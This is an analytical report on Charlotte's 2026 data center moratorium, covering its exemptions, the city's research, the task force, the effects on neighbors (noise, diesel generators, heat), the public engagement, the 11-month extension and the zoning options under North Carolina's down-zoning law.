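The Uptown exemption may have been more generous than state law required. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig told the committee that a project would be exempt if the developer submitted a full set of construction plans before the moratorium began (Anderson, 2026, *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*). Under the statute, a complete application alone does not usually exempt a project. If Digital Realty did not yet have a building permit and had not spent substantial sums in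 reliance on an earlier approval, the city could probably have made the project wait.

The council had voted 7–2 for the PowerHouse site in September 2023, according to WRAL TechWire's *Charlotte City Council OKs development of big data center* (2023). It approved Moores Chapel Road in May 2025 on a motion that Ajmera seconded, according to tldrgov's *City Council Zoning Meeting* (2025).

Reports of the two campuses' floor areas vary, partly because some count planned buildings and others count the most a developer could build. For PowerHouse, the figures range from 1.25 million square feet on the city's list to the 2.5 million allowed in Rhyne Land Holdings' *Rezoning Site Plan* (2023). For Moores Chapel Road, the city listed 2.34 million square feet of data center space and 224,000 of offices. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium Will Come Before Charlotte City Council* reported a potential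 3 million. Baxtel's *Digital Realty*, a trade directory page, lists the same figure as the maximum in the company's rezoning request.

Johnson later gave a figure of about 5.5 million square feet, probably by adding the 2.5 million allowed at PowerHouse to the 3 million Digital Realty had requested. The data center space listed for the two campuses in June totals about 3.6 million square feet. That is still more than three times the roughly one million square feet of server rooms, IT closets and data centers that WHQR reported from an inventory of the city's tax parcels. If PowerHouse's developer uses all the space the 2023 plan allows, the exempt projects could need more than 912 MW.

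## June to September 2026: what the city studied and heard

The council had set aside the first half of the 150 days, until August 22, for research. Heather Bolick, Charlotte's chief sustainability officer, led the staff working group, which also included people from the city manager's office and the technology and communications departments.

By August 3, day 56 of the pause, staff had changed permitting and zoning procedures so that every office applied the moratorium the same way, and had written criteria for exempting projects. They were also tracking inquiries and attempted applications, according to the City of Charlotte. The August presentation doesn't give a total, which would be the best measure of how much development the pause was holding back.

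### The focus group and the task force

Two groups from outside city government helped the staff. A focus group met on July 9 to review information about data centers with technical experts and identify what else the city needed to learn. A community task force began meeting on August 14 to recommend policies to the council. Each group had 19 members, and four people served on both.

| Focus group | Members | Task force | Members |
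|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and community groups | 9 | Council members' appointees | 11 |
| Commercial real estate | 3 | Business-district organizations | 3 |
| Environmental groups | 2 | City advisory bodies | 3 |
| UNC Charlotte | 2 | UNC Charlotte | 1 |
| Utility experts | 2 | Environmental group | 1 |
| Data center trade group | 1 | | |

Staff probably chose the focus group members, though the city's list of members doesn't show who did. At least four members had spoken at the May hearing. One was Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, who had testified about how little the public knows of data centers' water use, according to WHQR (2026). Another, Craig Reynolds, had spoken in favor of the moratorium. Dan Diorio, vice president of policy at the Data Center Coalition, represented the industry in the group.

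Each of the 11 council members picked one person for the task force, and staff filled the remaining seats. The roster in the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026) includes Robert Cox, the UNC Charlotte energy researcher; Jeff Robbins, who runs the environmental group Clean AIRE NC; and Douglas Welton, the planning commission chair, who had blamed the moratorium mostly on fear. Welton had told Fahey in June that data centers were causing a lot of noise nationally, but that whether the noise was valid was "a different story."

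No data center company had a seat on the task force, and neither did the industry's trade group, although some of the council's appointees may have had business ties not listed on the roster. Duke Energy, the utility that would supply Charlotte's data centers, had no seat on the task force or the focus group. The focus group's electricity expert was the chief executive of EnergyUnited, a power cooperative.

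The task force could only make recommendations, although city staff had promised it "real decision-making influence", and it had little time to make them. The plan divided data center policy into nine topics, each with a presentation by experts, and scheduled seven meetings between August 14 and September 24, the last only if needed. Together, the seven meetings would have lasted 16.5 hours, or less than two hours per topic even without introductions.

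The task force's schedule put its fourth meeting on September 3, but the city's notice for that evening, City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Community Task Force Meeting 3* (2026), lists it as the third, so the meeting planned for August 27 apparently didn't take place. According to Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting #1* (2026), a brief summary on a website for government contractors, members at the first meeting went over the difference between by-right projects and rezonings and discussed whether the city should treat data centers differently based on size. The second meeting covered water and energy.

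By September 8 the task force was asking for more time, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*. It still had not settled its recommendations in late October, when the City of Charlotte listed "consolidate their policy recommendations" among the tasks for the coming year.

### The World Resources Institute's report

The city's main outside research was a report on data center impacts by the World Resources Institute (WRI), which the city describes as a partner. WRI described the known effects of data centers and what local governments elsewhere in the country were doing about them, and assessed some of the environmental effects specific to Charlotte. It made no direct recommendations for the city's rules.

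In June, staff told a council committee that an environmental consultant would "conduct independent research and make recommendations" during the 150 days. If WRI was meant to fill that role, the city received research but no recommendations. The city now plans to have a consultant write detailed requirements and policy language during the extension. On September 28, the city also said it needed more time to look at WRI's research, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026).

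*Powering Progress*, a national article from the World Resources Institute (WRI), gives some idea of the group's outlook. It estimates that American data centers have 58 to 64 gigawatts of power capacity and could reach 194 by 2035. Their share of the country's electricity use could rise from 5.9% to 20%. The article criticizes developers and local officials for making deals in private, and recommends community benefits agreements, in which a developer commits to specific benefits for nearby residents. That remedy assumes that companies will keep building data centers.

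City staff gave the council's planning committee a summary of data center impacts on August 3. The slides don't name WRI as a source, so they are best read as the staff's own findings. They cover electricity and water only in general terms: data centers can need new power plants and grid equipment, and their water use depends mainly on cooling technology, size and climate. The slides are more useful on the effects nearby residents would notice.

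### Noise

A data center's cooling fans run day and night, and the larger ones produce a low hum. Low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, so a neighbor may hear the hum indoors after the rest of the noise has faded. Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, a scale that gives less weight to low sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the scale subtracts about 26 decibels from the reading. An operator could therefore comply with the limit while a neighbor still had trouble sleeping. In August, staff listed "low frequency (humming) concerns" as something they were still evaluating.

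In open air, sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 70 decibels at 50 feet would measure about 58 at 200 feet. Walls, hills and the number of machines change the result. Staff warned the committee against treating noise as "a uniform characteristic of all data centers", because noise varies with a site's design, operation and surroundings.

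Charlotte lacked evidence of how loud data center noise would be at a particular house. The August slides contain no decibel readings, and neither hyperscale campus was running yet. Staff could measure noise at one of the city's existing data centers, but that would reveal little about a 400 MW campus with many more fans.

### Air pollution

Backup generators usually burn diesel. The engine gets hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone on sunny days. The exhaust also contains fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometers wide, which can travel deep into the lungs. The harm from both pollutants is well established, but it is much harder to say how much of either a data center adds to the air its neighbors breathe.

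How much a data center's generators pollute depends above all on how long they run. A generator tested for an hour a month runs 12 hours a year, plus any outages. If a company used the same machine as its main source of power, it could run for nearly all of the year's 8,760 hours. The staff summary groups both uses together in its warning about pollution from fossil fuels "used to power or back up data centers", though they pose very different risks to neighbors. Pollution from one of Duke's gas plants, by contrast, falls most heavily on people near the plant, who may live far from the data center.

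The number of generators also matters. If each could supply 3 MW, American Tower's project on Hood Road would need one. PowerHouse, the campus under construction in University City, would need at least 100 to back up its whole load, not counting spares. Even short tests could add up on a campus that size, especially if the operator ran many generators on the same day.

Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles from the University City site, told WSOC-TV that there was "not enough attention and priority given to the health effects" and that data centers didn't belong in residential communities. She also said there had been little chance to learn about the project before the council approved it in 2023. The staff slides aren't enough to determine whether people at that distance face a health risk. That would require estimating the campus's emissions and where the wind would carry them,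 then taking measurements once the generators were in place.

### Local heat

Nearly all of a data center's electricity ends up as heat, so its power use is a good estimate of the heat it releases. Full midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts to each square meter of ground. At 300 MW, PowerHouse would release as much heat as midday sun delivers to about 74 acres, and it would release that heat at night too. Hood Road, at 3 MW, would release as much as midday sun delivers to about three-quarters of an acre.

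It is less clear how much a data center would warm nearby neighborhoods. Staff told the committee that waste heat, together with the roofs and pavement of a large campus, "can measurably increase local ambient temperatures", but gave no figure. Jacob Scheff, a scientist at UNC Charlotte, said some studies had found that neighborhoods right downwind of a data center could be "maybe a degree or two hotter" than they would otherwise have been, according to UNC Charlotte's *Jacob (Jack) Scheff joins Queen City News to discuss the environmental impact*.

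A study by Cambridge researchers has attracted bolder headlines. Gadget Review's *Data Centers Are Making North Carolina Hotter, New Study Reveals* quotes them as calling the effect on local regions "non-negligible and rather remarkable". But the study relied on satellite readings of land surface temperature, which can differ a good deal from air temperature. Replacing a field with a roof and a parking lot makes the surface hotter even if nobody turns on a server, so the readings are good evidence that a site has changed but weaker evidence about the heat from the computers.

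Gadget Review also reports that parts of Raleigh are already 20 degrees hotter than areas with tree cover. If so, clearing trees for a campus could matter as much to the neighbors as the waste heat.

Closed-loop cooling saves water but warms the nearby air more than evaporative cooling, which carries much of the heat away in water vapor. Developers who promise it, as American Tower did, are to some extent trading lower water use for more local heat. Companies could also reuse the heat, and RTI International mentions that several European cities are building systems to do so. It warns that uncaptured heat can force nearby buildings to use more cooling.

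### Land use, and whether size should matter

The evidence on land use is the least specific. Staff told the committee that large campuses "can alter development patterns and affect nearby properties", particularly near homes. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer residents' question about Hood Road, which was what would happen to the value of their houses. WRI adds that data centers increase competition for land. In a 2026 guide for urban planners, Liang lists changes to the look of a neighborhood along with traffic, noise and air pollution, and asks who bears the burdens of this kind of growth and whether that is fair. A planner can't judge fairness without knowing where the projects go, and the August slides don't map them.

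The real estate industry repeated its objection from the May hearing that much of the criticism applied only to hyperscale campuses. In a June summary for public officials, REBIC contrasted a 30,000-square-foot edge installation inside an office building with an AI campus drawing more than 1,000 MW, and argued that "sound policy starts with that distinction."

Forest City's experience partly supports the industry's case. WFAE (2026) reported that Janet Mason, the town manager, called Meta an excellent neighbor whose employees had handed out supplies after Hurricane Helene. The data center brought few jobs but also few of the usual problems, and Mason said the town was "shocked at how little water they used". However, Meta's site is far smaller than the two campuses Charlotte had approved.

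People on the other side of the debate also wanted the city to distinguish data centers by size. Kasey Moraveck, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, had suggested at the May hearing that the council add a new land use category to the UDO. By August, staff were listing new categories for hyperscale sites among the public's requests. The industry hoped to spare small data centers from rules meant for large ones, while many residents hoped to restrict the large ones.

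A 3 MW data center will never strain the power grid or the water supply as a 400 MW campus could, but noise and generator exhaust also depend on distance. A small data center 100 feet from a bedroom could bother someone sleeping there more than a huge one a mile away. The industry is right that edge sites need different treatment, but that doesn't justify exempting them from all rules about fans and generators. For noise and exhaust, the distance to the nearest home may be a better test than floor area.

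### The survey and the public sessions

The city asked the wider public for its views in August and September. On August 20, Ajmera moderated panels of city staff, environmental advocates and industry representatives at a town hall, as Turner (2026), in *'Data centers are not priorities over citizens'*, reported. A week earlier, the City of Charlotte had announced six two-hour sessions for September, where residents could ask questions and give feedback:

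| Date | Place |
|---|---|
| September 2, afternoon | Hornets Nest Park |
| September 10, evening | One Water Facility, West Tyvola Road |
| September 15, evening | Project 658, Central Avenue |
| September 25, midday | Online |
| September 26, late afternoon | University City United Methodist Church |
| September 29, evening | Online |

All six took place. Staff had also planned an online map where residents could leave comments by district from August 17 to October 4. The city announced a survey on August 25, about a week later than planned, and kept it open until October 2. The survey would ask people to rank their concerns and identify solutions they might support, according to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026).

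On its question-and-answer page, last updated on October 28, the city says only that staff compiled the feedback from the sessions for the council. The page has no attendance figures, survey totals or rankings. The most detailed public account of residents' views is still the list that staff showed the committee on August 3, before the survey and the sessions began. The residents' worries on that list were much the same as at the May hearing. Residents also wanted earlier notice of projects and wanted data center operators to pay a fair share of energy and water costs.

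Any totals the city publishes may not reflect opinion across Charlotte, because participants chose to take part, and someone who lives beside a proposed site has far more reason to do so than someone across town. A large number of responses wouldn't fix that. If 80% of respondents wanted stricter rules, the council would know that many of the most interested residents did, but not what share of Charlotte agreed. The city would have to survey a random sample to find that out.

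Feedback from volunteers is more useful for finding problems than for counting opinions. If one resident describes a hum that keeps the family awake, staff have reason to measure it, even if that resident isn't typical. The ranking question could also help because it makes people choose between conflicting goals, such as saving water and saving electricity.

The timing made the feedback harder to use. The task force was scheduled to meet for the last time on September 24, before three of the six sessions and eight days before the survey closed. Even if it had kept to its schedule, it would have had to finish its recommendations without the full results. After the survey closed, staff had 34 days left to draft rules, publish them, hold a public hearing and bring them to a vote.

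## September and October 2026: why the city wanted more time, and the vote

By early September, city officials had decided they could not write data center rules before the moratorium ended on November 5. On September 8, day 92 of the pause, the council's Transportation, Planning and Development Committee backed an extension of up to nine months. Only one of the city's six public sessions had taken place by then, and the survey was to stay open for more than three weeks.

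WSOC-TV reported that the community task force asked for the extra time, while WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* attributed the request to city staff. The two reports also give different reasons for it.

### The argument for nine more months

Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said staff needed to work on monitoring air pollution and on how much noise to allow. The task force wanted time to hear from more residents, to work with state agencies such as the Department of Environmental Quality, and to study what other cities had done.

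Air pollution is the best of these reasons for more time, because Charlotte doesn't control the air quality rules and could not have finished that work alone. The city has more control over noise, but staff had no decibel readings to show in August, and it is hard to choose a limit without knowing how loud the machines are.

The wish to study other cities' policies is harder to defend. In June, staff had promised to do that research in the first 75 days, which ended on August 22. The task force had met only three times by September 8 and may have wanted to study the policies itself, but a critic could fairly ask why the staff research hadn't made that unnecessary.

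The task force also argued that the city should change all its data center rules at once, because if the council adopted them piecemeal, it might need more moratoriums later and businesses wouldn't know what to expect. The terms staff had proposed for the first pause partly support this argument. Under those terms, the pause would end early if the council adopted specific standards for data centers, so a first batch of rules might have let applications resume before the rest were ready.

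A tighter noise ordinance would not need landowners' consent, and it could apply to the two exempt hyperscale campuses once they are running. But if the city holds the ordinance back until everything else is ready, neighbors will not get it until the slowest item is done.

Dimple Ajmera, who had pushed for the moratorium since April, doubted that enough time was left to address residents' concerns thoroughly. "Charlotte should establish clear rules for our residents and our businesses to follow," she said.

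### Counting the days

| Day | Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 8 | First pause begins |
| 67 | August 14 | Task force starts meeting |
| 75 | August 22 | Research phase ends |
| 78 | August 25 | Survey opens |
| 92 | September 8 | Committee backs an extension |
| 108 | September 24 | Last task force meeting on the original schedule |
| 112 | September 28 | Council schedules a hearing on the extension |
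| 116 | October 2 | Survey closes |
| 126 | October 12 | Public hearing |
| 140 | October 26 | Council votes for the extension |
| 150 | November 5 | Original end date |

New data center rules would have needed a public hearing and a council vote. The council took 28 days between scheduling a hearing and adopting the first pause in May and June, and 28 days again for the extension. The survey closed 34 days before the pause was due to end. At the council's earlier pace, the city would have had only six days to read the answers, settle the task force's recommendations and write the rules before scheduling a hearing.

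The council could have moved faster by voting on the night of the hearing. It would still have had to give about two weeks' notice, the period city staff cited in June for the hearing on the first pause. That would have left staff about 20 days for drafting, which is very little for a subject the city had divided into nine topics.

Officials were right in September that they could not finish by November 5, but they had set the schedule themselves. They did not convene the task force until day 67 or open the survey until day 78, although staff had told the committee in June to expect recommended actions in late summer.

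There were earlier signs that 150 days would be tight. In April, Mayor Vi Lyles estimated that staff recommendations could take until October 27, nine days before the pause would end, according to Government Technology. On August 3, before the task force had met, a timeline in a City of Charlotte (2026) presentation already gave the council the choice of adopting changes to the ordinance or extending the moratorium at the end of the pause.

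The first pause was also short. Of the twelve other North Carolina moratoriums on the city's June list, only Durham's and Brevard's were shorter. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, an advocacy guide for local campaigns, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a meaningful chance to take part. That figure is a judgment by moratorium supporters, but Charlotte's experience is consistent with it.

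The lack of a consultant's recommendations probably also delayed the city. The World Resources Institute (WRI) report contained none, so someone still had to turn the research into ordinance language. The city hasn't presented its new consultant as a replacement for the one staff promised in June, but the assignment covers the part of that promise that WRI's report didn't fulfill. If the task force had had a draft by August, it could have spent its meetings debating the wording.

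### From nine months to eleven

WFAE had reported that the full council would vote on the extension on September 14. The council could not legally do so, because an extension of this length needs a public hearing first. Instead, staff gave an update that evening as part of the city manager's report. On September 28, the council voted to hold the hearing on October 12.

The city's reasons had changed somewhat by then. WSOC-TV reported that, besides reading WRI's report, staff needed to do technical research on tools such as "capacity verification and cooling standards". Capacity verification presumably means making a developer show that there is enough water or power for a project before the city approves it. Cooling standards are more surprising, since staff had concluded that Charlotte can't require a particular cooling system.

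By October 12 the proposed extension had grown to 11 months. The city's question-and-answer page gives no reason for the increase. One likely cause is the longer list of work, which now included hiring a consultant. Another is that the city may have chosen October 18, 2027 because the council would be meeting that day to vote on zoning. That date is a third Monday, and the council had scheduled American Tower's rezoning hearing for third Mondays in April, May and June 2026. Nine months from November 5 would have ended the pause on Thursday, August 5, 2027.

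The official explanation was still general three days before the vote, when WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council to vote on extending data center moratorium* (2026) reported only that staff wanted more research on the impact of data centers and on regulatory options.

### The October hearing and a statewide poll

Turner (2026) reports in *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* that at the October 12 hearing, residents asked the council to extend the ban and workers asked the council to lift it. In May, many of the neutral or opposed speakers worked in real estate. The workers who spoke in October had a more immediate stake, and some council members took up their concerns two weeks later.

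In WSOC-TV's *City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause* (2026), Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, said data center construction had given her steady work, in assignments that typically last 18 to 24 months, and that she had been able to buy a house and pay off a lot of debt. She also shared some of the residents' worries. "I don't want to build things that are going to hurt me," she said, and she didn't want them to hurt her child or community either.

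Ulysses Agard, who lives steps from American Tower's Hood Road property, wanted the pause extended. He had chosen the neighborhood for its peace and quiet and worried about noise and demand on utilities. American Tower had told the station in April that its heating and cooling noise would be comparable to that of office systems. A 3 MW data center must shed several times as much heat as an ordinary office building of the same size, so the company would need quieter equipment, good screening or enough distance to keep the noise at that level.

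The same article reported a poll of North Carolina adults that SurveyUSA had conducted earlier in October for WSOC and WRAL, a Raleigh station. WSOC-TV described the answers in two groups:

| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Encourage development, or allow it if companies pay the full cost of energy, water and infrastructure | 43% |
| Favor a temporary pause, or oppose additional development | 42% |

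The remaining 15% were presumably unsure or gave another answer. A one-point gap is too small to show which group is larger, because a typical statewide poll has a margin of error of several points.

The result is hard to apply to Charlotte because it combines people who would encourage data centers with people who would accept them only on strict conditions, and people who want a pause with people who want no more data centers at all. Someone who thinks companies should pay their full costs could also support a pause while officials work out how to make them do so. That person would count toward the 43%, although Charlotte's council gave much the same reason for its moratorium. Separate percentages for the four positions would be more useful.

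Unlike the city's survey and public sessions, the poll did not rely on people already interested in data centers. But it covered all of North Carolina, so opinion in Charlotte may differ.

### The vote on October 26

The council approved the extension unanimously. Kimberly Owens, who had voted in April against holding a hearing, said the council had no other option, according to Turner.

The council had other options, including the nine-month extension that the committee had backed in September or a pause for hyperscale projects only. Letting the moratorium end on November 5 would have been the riskiest choice, because developers could again have applied to build by right in several zoning districts. WSOC-TV's *City leaders call for data center moratorium* (2026) reported seven such districts, while Axios reported eight. Under the state's permit choice rule, a developer who submitted a complete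 application in November could have kept the old rules even if the council adopted new ones in December. If Owens meant that the city had to avoid a gap, she had a good point.

The ordinance itself has to give more detail than her remark did and state why the alternatives were inadequate. ECO TIP accused Chatham County of ignoring this requirement.

Several council members told the meeting how they hoped to use the time. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) quotes Ed Driggs as saying the council had the length of the moratorium "to do what we think is necessary". JD Mazuera Arias wanted the state to give back some of the city's authority over how it plans and develops land. LaWana Mayfield asked how far data centers would have to be from existing and proposed homes.

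Danté Anderson emphasized the benefits, calling data centers "an economic opportunity that we're seeing expand throughout the country". Other council members passed on labor unions' complaints that the moratorium was keeping union workers from new work. No one voted against the extension on those grounds, which suggests that even the council members most interested in jobs preferred to settle the rules first.

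WSOC-TV reported that the council was waiting mainly for the state legislature, which was considering bills on data centers, including a two-year statewide moratorium. In September, the city had based its case mostly on work that its own staff and volunteers had to finish. The change matters because Charlotte can speed up its own work but can't control when or whether the legislature acts.

### The terms and the work plan

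The extension adds 347 days to the moratorium, or a little over 11 months. Turner's headline gives 11 months, while WSOC-TV reported "another year", which is close counting from the night of the vote. The moratorium could last 497 days in total, longer than any of the twelve others on the city's June list were due to last when adopted.

The pause can last until October 18, 2027 at the latest. The city could end it sooner if it has new rules ready, according to Alex (2026) in *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027*, an article in Creative Loafing Charlotte. Alex adds that the pause also covers Charlotte's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the land just outside the city limits where the city controls development.

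As before, existing data centers can keep operating and exempt projects can go ahead. City attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite said in June that the first phase of PowerHouse, the campus in University City, was exempt, according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026). The later phases can probably go ahead too, because the City of Charlotte says on its question-and-answer page that a moratorium does not halt "approved development projects or adopted rezonings".

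American Tower may now have to wait until October 2027 for its Hood Road hearing, about 18 months after the original date. The company requested the first month of that delay.

The city has announced four kinds of work for the extension:

- Staff will consult more experts and develop the "tools needed to ensure responsible data center development".
- The task force will review research, meet policy experts and consolidate its recommendations.
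- A consultant will work on policy language and on detailed requirements for reducing the harm data centers cause.
- The city will coordinate with the outside bodies that regulate matters beyond its control.

The city will also continue public engagement, but it said in late October that it would publish a timeline only after finishing a new plan. For the first pause, it had given one date for the end of the research and another for the vote. If the council again takes 28 days from scheduling a hearing to voting, staff will need draft rules by about September 20, 2027. That gives the consultant and the task force a little under 11 months from the October vote, if the city can hire the consultant quickly.

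### Whether the extension meets the legal test

The city could lawfully extend the pause only if it had taken the feasible steps it proposed in June and could point to new facts. The August presentation described the first requirement more loosely than the statute does, as "good-faith efforts toward the goals of the original moratorium". The table compares the steps the city described publicly in June with what it had done by the vote.

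| Step described in June | Position on October 26 |
|---|---|
| Study the effects of data centers | Staff summary and WRI report complete |
| Look at other communities' rules | Covered by WRI, but the task force wanted more time |
| Set up a working group from several departments | Done |
| Have a consultant do research and make recommendations | Research from WRI, but no recommendations |
| Propose any necessary changes to city rules | Not done |

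A judge would start from the schedule in the June ordinance, which may differ from these public descriptions. If the wording is similar, the missing rule changes may not hurt the city much, because its web page promised only "any necessary" amendments and a legislative process "if warranted". The city can also argue that writing good rules by November 5 was not feasible. A developer could reply that the city was at fault for starting the task force and the survey so late.

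The missing recommendations are harder to explain, since the city could presumably have hired a consultant in June to make some. The city's best answer would be that it chose WRI for the research and needed to see the results before deciding what else to commission.

The city also has to identify new facts. WRI's report is the best candidate because it assesses some environmental effects specific to Charlotte and did not exist when the council adopted the first pause. Residents' comments at the six sessions could count too, especially if they raised problems that nobody had mentioned in May. That the work took longer than planned is a much weaker reason, because if it were enough, a city could get an extension by working slowly.

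Action by the state legislature offers mixed support for the extension. WSOC-TV reported by June 4, four days before the first vote, that the North Carolina House was advancing new restrictions on data centers, so Charlotte would have to rely on a later development. Waiting for the state also fits poorly with the rule that a moratorium may last no longer than the local government needs, because nobody knows how long the legislature will take.

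The city probably has a reasonable defense, since it can document months of research and public meetings. Choosing 11 months over nine would be harder to justify unless the ordinance explains why.

### The economic case against a longer pause

According to REBIC's industry summary, Duke Energy spreads the cost of new power plants across its customers wherever a data center is built, but property tax goes to the local governments where it stands. Together, these points make a strong argument against the moratorium. If a developer who can't apply in Charlotte builds elsewhere on Duke's grid in North Carolina, people in Charlotte will still share the cost of the extra power, and another community will collect the tax.

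Salisbury, which began allowing applications in June, could be such a community. The tax at stake is large. According to the summary, a data center's tax assessment is ten times that of an e-commerce warehouse on the same parcel, and the data center places little demand on schools and roads.

The summary's main local example is Maiden, a small town northwest of Charlotte where Apple has invested more than $6 billion. Over 15 years, the town cut its tax rate from $0.40 to $0.38 while paying for a new fire station, police headquarters, town hall and community center. If those rates are per $100 of property value, as is usual in North Carolina, the owner of a $300,000 house saves $60 a year. The new public buildings were probably worth more to residents than the tax cut. But Charlotte is many times larger, so one data center would make far less difference to its budget.

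If a project went elsewhere, Charlotte would also not have to supply its water, and residents would not have to live beside its fans and generators. Whether the tax revenue outweighs those benefits depends on the project and the site. That is a reason to have good rules, but not necessarily to spend 16 months writing them.

According to the summary, 48 North Carolina projects advanced through Duke Energy in 2025, representing $24 billion in investment and 40,000 jobs. That is more than 800 jobs per project, while a typical data center employs 20 to 50 people. The total must include temporary construction jobs, other kinds of business or both, so it can't show how many permanent jobs Charlotte would lose. Apple's campus in Maiden, with about 400 employees, is a better guide to how many people a very large data center can employ.

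The summary also cites more than $64 billion in American projects that organized opposition delayed or stopped between May 2024 and March 2025. That figure combines delays with cancellations, which affect a city very differently, because a project that arrives in Charlotte a year late still brings in tax revenue for decades.

It is unclear how many developers would wait. Some may be able to, since the industry estimates that a new substation takes two to three years and that generators and backup power equipment take more than 42 weeks to arrive. A developer could do part of the utility work during the pause. But ECO TIP said it needed proof of zoning to keep its place in Duke's queue for power. If a Charlotte developer can't get similar proof during the moratorium, an 11-month pause could delay its project by much more than 11 months. Developers considering several states at once may not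 take that risk.

According to the summary, construction workers on data center projects earn roughly 60% above the local median, and data centers made up 43.3% of private office construction in the United States in the year ending July 2025. Electricians who lose this work may therefore find fewer other large projects to move to.

The exempt projects reduce the effect on jobs for now. A hyperscale campus whose developer applied in November 2026 would probably not have needed many electricians for a year or more, because the permits, site work and much of the structure come first. The pause is more likely to leave a gap in jobs later, when work on the exempt campuses slows down. But workers could start sooner on small data centers inside existing buildings.

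Those same exemptions weaken the case for the pause, which holds back 3 MW on Hood Road while at least 712 MW goes ahead elsewhere in the city. Alex, citing the television station WCCB, reports that council member Renee Johnson raised the approved hyperscale campuses at the October discussion. A longer moratorium does not affect those campuses, so its value depends on how many other projects developers would have proposed, which nobody outside the city staff can estimate well.

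The council could have used the extension to treat small data centers differently, as the industry wants. It didn't need to rewrite the city's zoning definition first, because a moratorium can include its own size limit. The AI Now Institute's guide cites Groton, Connecticut, which paused only data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. A higher limit in Charlotte, set by floor area and power use, could have let edge sites apply while the city studied the large ones. But Charlotte would have had to judge those sites under its old rules, even the ones close to homes.

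Groton also shows why developers worry about what follows a pause. The town later banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, less than a third of the size planned for Hood Road. North Carolina's down-zoning law would make a similar ban very hard to adopt in Charlotte wherever zoning already allows data centers.

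## Zoning, noise and site rules under study

Two days after the council extended the moratorium, the City of Charlotte still described bringing in a consultant to write policy language as a future step. The rules it may adopt by October 2027 are therefore mostly ideas. The fullest list of them dates from August 3, when city staff showed the council's planning committee tables of measures the city already takes, can take, can't take, and is still evaluating. Staff listed a measure as "can do" if they thought the city had the authority to adopt it, even if no one had drafted or formally proposed it.

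| Measure | Staff's view in August | Outside reviewer likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Notices to neighbors or an informational meeting | Can do | Not mentioned |
| Updated noise ordinance | Can do, but wording under evaluation | Not mentioned |
| Noise mitigation plan with each application | Can do | Yes |
| Lighting study with each application | Can do | Yes |
| Air quality assessment with each application | Can do | Yes |
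| Decommissioning plan with each application | Can do | Yes |
| Stricter lighting limits | Under evaluation | Not mentioned |
| Fossil-fuel generators only for emergencies and testing | Under evaluation | Not mentioned |
| New definition, with extra requirements for high-intensity sites | Under evaluation | Not mentioned |
| Removing data centers from districts that now allow them | Can't do | Not applicable |

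Charlotte already has general rules on setbacks, height, landscaping and screening. The list does not name a special setback for data centers, but a longer distance from homes would presumably be one of the extra requirements for high-intensity sites. When LaWana Mayfield asked about that distance on October 26, she also asked about "proposed residential" land, according to WSOC-TV. A distance measured only to existing houses would not protect an approved but unbuilt subdivision.

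The list has grown since August. By September, staff also wanted to work on air pollution monitoring, WFAE reported. Monitoring measures the air once a data center's generators are in place, whereas an assessment submitted with an application predicts emissions. Mecklenburg County issues the air permits, so the city would probably need its help.

### Where to draw the line between small and large

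The UDO has one definition for every data center, from Hood Road to the hyperscale campuses. A separate definition for large data centers would let the city write stricter rules for them without burdening the rest. Staff have not suggested a cutoff for what counts as large.

Durham County's nine-month moratorium, adopted on August 24, stops new data centers larger than 100,000 square feet and expansions that would exceed that size. The commissioners had considered banning all data centers but worried about companies that needed small ones, especially around Research Triangle Park, according to Jones (2026) in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*. Smaller sites are exempt only if they use closed-loop cooling, WFDD (2026) reported.

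Zoning text from Rush County, Indiana (2026) also uses power to sort data centers into tiers. Its lower tier covers those with less than 50,000 square feet "and/or" less than 5 MW. This wording is best avoided because, if meeting either test is enough, a 40,000-square-foot building drawing 16 MW would count as small, and so would a huge building drawing 4 MW.

Power is a better test than floor area, because a limit on floor area alone could allow the kind of building that worries people. A 100,000-square-foot building would need about 7.5 MW at the density planned for Hood Road, but 24 to 40 MW at the density planned for PowerHouse. Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments around Raleigh and Durham, describes AI computing centers as smaller in floor area but needing more intensive cooling.

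Where Charlotte sets the size threshold also affects how colocation sites are regulated. Digital Realty's Uptown building, at 165,000 square feet and 12 MW, is too big for Durham County's exemption and for Rush County's lower tier. But it would count as small under the industry's usual hyperscale threshold of 100 MW. Charlotte may need three size classes, or a rule based on distance and noise instead of size.

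### The definition and the down-zoning law

Staff attached the same warning about the 2024 down-zoning law to the new definition and to removing data centers from zoning districts. But they listed removal as something the city can't do and the definition as still under evaluation. They evidently saw some room for a definition, and the law's wording helps explain how much.

*New Limits on Down-Zoning in North Carolina* (Joyce and Lovelady, 2025), a UNC School of Government presentation, presents the law as four questions. The first is whether the change amends the zoning text or map. If it does, the other three apply the law's tests on density, uses and nonconformities. If the answer to any of those three is yes, the amendment is void unless the owners consent.

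A new definition amends the zoning text, but it need not restrict development. The city could split the present land use into "small data center" and "hyperscale data center" and allow both wherever it now allows data centers. That would not reduce the permitted density, remove a permitted use or put any existing building in violation. Because only the names would change, the city could adopt the definition without anyone's consent.

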